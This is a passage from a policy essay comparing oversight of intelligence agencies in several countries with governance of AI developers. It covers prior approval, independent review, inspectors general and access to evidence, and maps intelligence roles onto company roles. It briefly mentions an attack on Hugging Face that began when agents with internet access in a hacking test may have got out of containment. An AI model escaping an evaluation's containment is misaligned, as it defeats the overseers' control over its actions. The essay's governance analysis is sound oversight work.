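The court found, by 15 votes to 2, that Sweden had violated the right to private life. One of three shortcomings was the inspectorate's dual role, which meant it reviewed its own work, together with the lack of reasoned decisions. The others concerned the destruction of some intercepted material and the sharing of intelligence with foreign partners. A smaller panel of the same court had found no violation in 2018, and the Venice Commission had written in 2015 that the Swedish and German systems had definite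 advantages over the others it studied.

### Asking first or checking later

Norway's ban on consultation protects the committee's judgement, but a review after the event can come too late. If an agency reads a journalist's messages and identifies her source, a later finding that it broke the law won't make the source anonymous again.

Requiring permission in advance can prevent this kind of harm. It also means that the agency has to go "outside of itself" and convince an independent person that a measure is necessary, according to a 2007 Venice Commission report quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*. In that case, a government minister gave the permission for secret surveillance by an anti-terrorism force. The court held that a politician in the executive could not provide the necessary guarantees.

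A dispute over Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) briefings illustrates the case for keeping overseers out of operational decisions. In 2002, the CIA briefed senior members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, then the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, about its harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects. When the programme became a scandal, its defenders cited the briefings as evidence that Congress had known and hadn't objected. Pelosi said in 2009 that the CIA had told her it wasn't using waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, but the CIA's records suggested otherwise. Congress therefore had to argue about what its own members had known as well as investigate what the agency had done.

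Those members shared the responsibility but had no power to refuse. Secrecy also prevented them from discussing what they had heard with experts or most of their colleagues. This kind of consultation is worse than either alternative, because a judge asked to grant a warrant at least receives a written application and can reject it.

The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights recommends two bodies. One, independent of both the agency and the government, would approve the most intrusive activities, such as bulk surveillance and hacking, before they begin. The other could review the first body's decisions. The approving body would still have a stake in having been right, but it wouldn't be the only one to examine the result.

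Approved operations also need a later check because the person who approves them may never learn how they went. The Venice Commission notes that judges rarely see the results of signals intelligence, since it seldom leads to a prosecution. A judge who approves a search based on a misleading application could go on approving similar searches for years.

Two expert bodies are expensive to run, and even one may be hard to staff. According to the Venice Commission, deciding which selectors an agency may use takes legal judgement, knowledge of intelligence techniques and some understanding of foreign policy. Even large states struggle to find people with all three, so the commission suggests mixing judges with other experts.

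### Two bodies in the Netherlands, one in Britain

The Netherlands adopted a strict division in its 2017 intelligence act. A service needs a minister's permission before it can tap a phone or hack a computer. The Investigatory Powers Commission, known by its Dutch initials TIB, then decides whether the permission is lawful, and the service can't go ahead if it isn't. At least two of the TIB's three members must have substantial experience as judges. A second body, the CTIVD, examines how the services use their powers. A separate department of the CTIVD handles complaints, which avoids much of the problem in Sweden.

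The services complained that this was too slow against state-backed hackers, who can move from one server to another in hours. A temporary act that took effect in July 2024 moved part of the work from the TIB to the CTIVD. In investigations of countries with offensive hacking programmes, the services can now follow a target to a new server under an existing permission. In return, the CTIVD gained the power to stop such an operation and order the destruction of data. Ministers can appeal either body's decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

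Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at these plans because he thought they removed too much of the prior review. The CTIVD's new power partly answers this objection, since the CTIVD can act before the damage spreads. But it has to notice the problem first, whereas the services had to ask the TIB beforehand. The CTIVD also now has a small share of control, so if it watches an operation for a month and lets it continue, it will find it a little harder to condemn that operation in its next report.

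In Britain, the same office approves warrants and inspects how agencies use them. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, must normally approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant for the most intrusive powers before it takes effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner heads both these judges and the inspectors who later visit the agencies to check how they used the warrants. If a judicial commissioner refuses a warrant, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide personally. The Commissioner could then be responsible for inspecting an operation that he or she had approved after a colleague refused it.

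Critics of the bill wanted two separate organisations for this reason. Defenders of the arrangement replied that judges make better decisions when they know what the inspectors have found. They could also point out that different people carry out the two tasks, and that a separate tribunal hears complaints.

Events in 2019 supported both sides. MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had serious problems with how it stored and deleted intercepted data. He sent in inspectors and concluded that MI5 had undoubtedly handled data unlawfully. Within weeks, the judges demanded more assurance before approving further warrants. They could respond this quickly because they and the inspectors worked for the same office. But they had already approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 was following the rules. In 2023 the tribunal found that people at MI5 had known of the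 problems for years and failed to tell the judges.

A separate inspectorate might have doubted MI5's assurances sooner, or it might have relied on them just as much. The episode does show that a judge's prior approval is reliable only if the agency has described its own safeguards accurately in the application, so someone still has to inspect the agency's computers after approval.

### Inspectors general and congressional committees

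The United States oversees its intelligence agencies both from within and through Congress. Within an agency, an inspector general leads audits and investigations. According to the Venice Commission's 2007 report, as quoted in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, the purpose of such offices is to give a government impartial assurance that its secret agencies are following its policies. American inspectors general also report to Congress.

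The law on the CIA shows how oversight can work when secrecy is necessary. The agency's director may block an inspector general's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must then give the reasons to the congressional intelligence committees.

These committees influence the agencies' budgets and have a legal right to know what the agencies are doing, but they depend on the agencies for most of their evidence. When the Senate committee investigated the CIA's interrogation programme, its staff had to read millions of pages on computers in a building that the CIA provided. Hundreds of documents disappeared from the system after the staff gained access to them. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly entered the committee's part of the network. The committee and the inspector general helped each other, since the committee had the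 standing to protest in public and the inspector general had the access to establish what had happened.

#### Removals since 2025

An inspector general's independence depends partly on how easily the government can remove them. Only the president can remove presidentially appointed inspectors general, and the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once without giving Congress that notice. Most worked in ordinary departments, but one oversaw the Defense Department, which includes several intelligence agencies.

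In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, partly because the president could have removed them again after giving 30 days' notice. The notice period is supposed to give Congress time to object, so it gives inspectors general little protection if Congress doesn't want to object.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines counter-terrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president removed three members. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. One seat was already vacant, so the removals left only one member. She and the staff could still do some work, but the board could no longer issue reports in its own name. In May a judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but in July an appeals court suspended the two members' return.

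Legislators can also lose their positions. In the same month as the other removals, the Speaker of the House replaced Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chairman of the House intelligence committee. Turner said the Speaker had mentioned concerns from Trump's circle, which the Speaker denied.

These cases don't prove that anyone was trying to hide misconduct. Presidents often want officials who share their views, and the offices of the dismissed inspectors general kept operating under temporary heads. But a temporary head who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid offending the person who makes the appointment. Britain gives its Investigatory Powers Commissioner more protection. The term lasts only three years, but the government can't end it early unless both Houses of Parliament agree, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

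### The same roles at an AI developer

Most of the people in an intelligence system have rough counterparts at a company that develops AI.

| Intelligence system | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Minister**, who directs the service | Chief executive, with the officer or team in charge of the safety framework | A minister has to answer to parliament |
| **Secret service** | Teams that train, test and run models | The teams produce something the company sells |
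| **Judge** who approves intrusive measures | Usually nobody outside management; at Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in limited cases | A judge has no duty to help the service succeed |
| **Inspector general** | Head of internal audit | An inspector general's powers come from a statute |
| **Expert overseer**, such as Norway's committee | Outside compliance reviewer or embedded evaluator | The company usually decides what the reviewer may see |
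| **Parliamentary committee** | Safety committee of the board | Directors may also have approved the rules |

In this comparison, a safety team that writes and interprets the framework belongs with the minister, even though outsiders may think of it as the company's watchdog. The same is true of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who both interprets the rules and handles reports of breaches, a mix of duties close to what the European court criticised in Sweden.

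The court's judgment binds states, not companies, but its reasoning doesn't depend on who the overseer works for. Its reasoning on remedies is also useful. Anthropic could reply that an outside reviewer checks its procedures about once a year. Sweden made a similar argument about its audit office, and the court asked whether the audits covered the decisions in question. If the reviewer confirmed that the officer had answered a report of a breach on time, but didn't check whether the answer was right, the conflict of interest would remain.

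The Norwegian rule is harder to copy in full because developers need expert advice about their safeguards and there are few experts. A company could apply the rule to individual reviewers, so that nobody who had advised on a safeguard would later check whether it complied with the framework. It could also let reviewers comment on current work but forbid managers from asking reviewers to approve it.

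Prior approval makes the most sense for acts that are rare and hard to undo, such as giving a highly capable model internet access for a hacking test. The attack on Hugging Face began during such a test. An independent approver could have asked how the evaluation team knew that the agents couldn't get out. Someone else would then need to check whether the answer was true, as MI5's history shows. Requiring outside permission for every use of every model would overwhelm the approver, who might start to sign requests without reading them.

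Two smaller legal requirements would take a developer little effort to copy. A Canadian minister who gives the security service written directions must send a copy to the review agency. If the officer in charge of a safety framework likewise had to send each interpretation to internal audit, a decision that "internal use" excludes research would reach the auditors as well as the forty engineers. A developer could also adopt the CIA's rule on blocked investigations and require a chief executive who stops an audit to give the board the reasons.

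### Where the comparison holds

Secrecy makes oversight difficult in much the same way at intelligence agencies and AI developers. An agency can't publish the names of its informants, and a developer shouldn't publish details that would help someone steal its models or bypass its safeguards. The public therefore has to rely on a few people who have seen the evidence. Those people need secure ways to handle it, and they may be unable to explain their conclusions fully.

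Overseers also depend on information from the organisation they oversee. GSDRC's *Controlling and overseeing intelligence services in democratic states* calls this a paradox, because a committee needs the agency's information to do its work but is supposed to be independent of the agency. The Senate staff who read the CIA's documents on the CIA's network were in much the same position as an outside researcher working on a device owned by OpenAI.

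Intelligence agencies often promise a foreign partner that they won't share its intelligence, then cite the promise when their own overseers ask to see it. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights wants overseers to be exempt from such promises, which otherwise give foreign agencies a veto over democratic scrutiny. An AI developer could similarly withhold records from safety reviewers if a contract with a customer or supplier forbade sharing them. It could avoid this by including an exception for the reviewers in its contracts.

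Overseers of intelligence agencies and of AI developers both need specialist knowledge. The Venice Commission doubts that members of parliament can supervise signals intelligence without technical help, and says they also have too little time. Part-time directors who oversee an AI developer have the same problems. The Commissioner for Human Rights recommends that the law allow overseers to hire independent specialists, particularly in information technology. A board's safety committee with its own budget could hire such specialists without a new law.

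Good relations between overseers and agencies can help oversight. In FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a study by the European Union's human rights agency, people involved in oversight described their dealings with the services as "cooperative and not adversarial". Some services invited overseers to watch them destroy data. An AI developer might similarly ask an outsider to witness the deletion of records it had promised not to keep. The study couldn't interview anyone from the services, so most of this praise came from the overseers, who have some incentive to think they are doing well. A friendly overseer can also become too trusting, so it helps if the agency invites them to observe something rather than approve it.

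The Venice Commission's 2007 report calls internal control the primary guarantee against abuse, as long as the staff are committed to democratic values, and describes external checks as a way to ensure that internal ones work. It adds that parliament's access usually depends on the executive, so parliament can't hold an agency to account if the government has lost control of it. The European Court of Human Rights has quoted this point. It is less true of expert bodies that can question officials and read files themselves. At an AI developer, a board that hears only from its chief executive is in parliament's position, and an embedded evaluator with wide access is closer to the expert body.

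By 2015 the commission had become less confident in internal checks on signals intelligence. It called them insufficient and wanted much stronger external oversight, partly because the technology and the agencies had grown so quickly. Rapid growth is at least as much of a problem at AI developers, where a procedure that worked for a few hundred staff may fail after a year of growth.

### Where it breaks down

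Voters can remove the government that runs a secret service, but nobody outside a company can vote out its chief executive, and the people a dangerous model might harm needn't be customers or shareholders. Elections are still a weak check on spying. DCAF points out that politicians win few votes by holding secret agencies to account, and may prefer not to know what the agencies are doing. But a parliament can rewrite an agency's mandate against the agency's wishes, while a developer writes its own safety framework.

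Intelligence agencies have reasons to exaggerate threats, because a frightening threat can justify larger budgets and wider powers. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model has more reason to understate its dangers, because it can profit from the release. An inspector at an intelligence agency might therefore ask whether a target is as dangerous as the application claims, while an auditor at a developer should more often ask whether the company has understated a model's risks.

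Spy agencies compete with foreign ones, and governments sometimes cite this competition to argue for looser rules. But a German agency is still bound by its legal limits when Russian agencies don't observe similar ones, whereas some AI developers allow themselves to relax a safeguard if a competitor operates without it. An overseer then has to judge the competitor's conduct as well, usually without access to the competitor.

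AI evaluators are also in a weaker position than intelligence overseers. Norway's intelligence service doesn't pay its oversight committee and can't replace it with a more agreeable one. AI developers often choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them.

Access to information is probably the largest difference. The Commissioner for Human Rights wants the law to guarantee overseers all the information they consider relevant to their work, whatever its classification, and to punish attempts to withhold it. Most outside evaluators of AI have only a contract, and the developer decides how much access to offer. The European Union's AI Office has a legal right to documents, and auditors under the proposed FRONTIER Act would have one too. A legal right doesn't guarantee access, as judges found with MI5, but it does make concealment illegal.

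AI developers are easier to check than intelligence agencies in a few respects. Anybody can test a model once it is on sale, while outsiders can't test a secret surveillance programme. Customers notice failures, and other developers may run their own tests. An engineer who reveals a company's safety breach may lose her job or face a lawsuit, but she is much less likely to go to prison than an intelligence officer who reveals a state secret. None of this helps much with models that a developer uses only internally, because outsiders see about as little of them as they do of a secret service.
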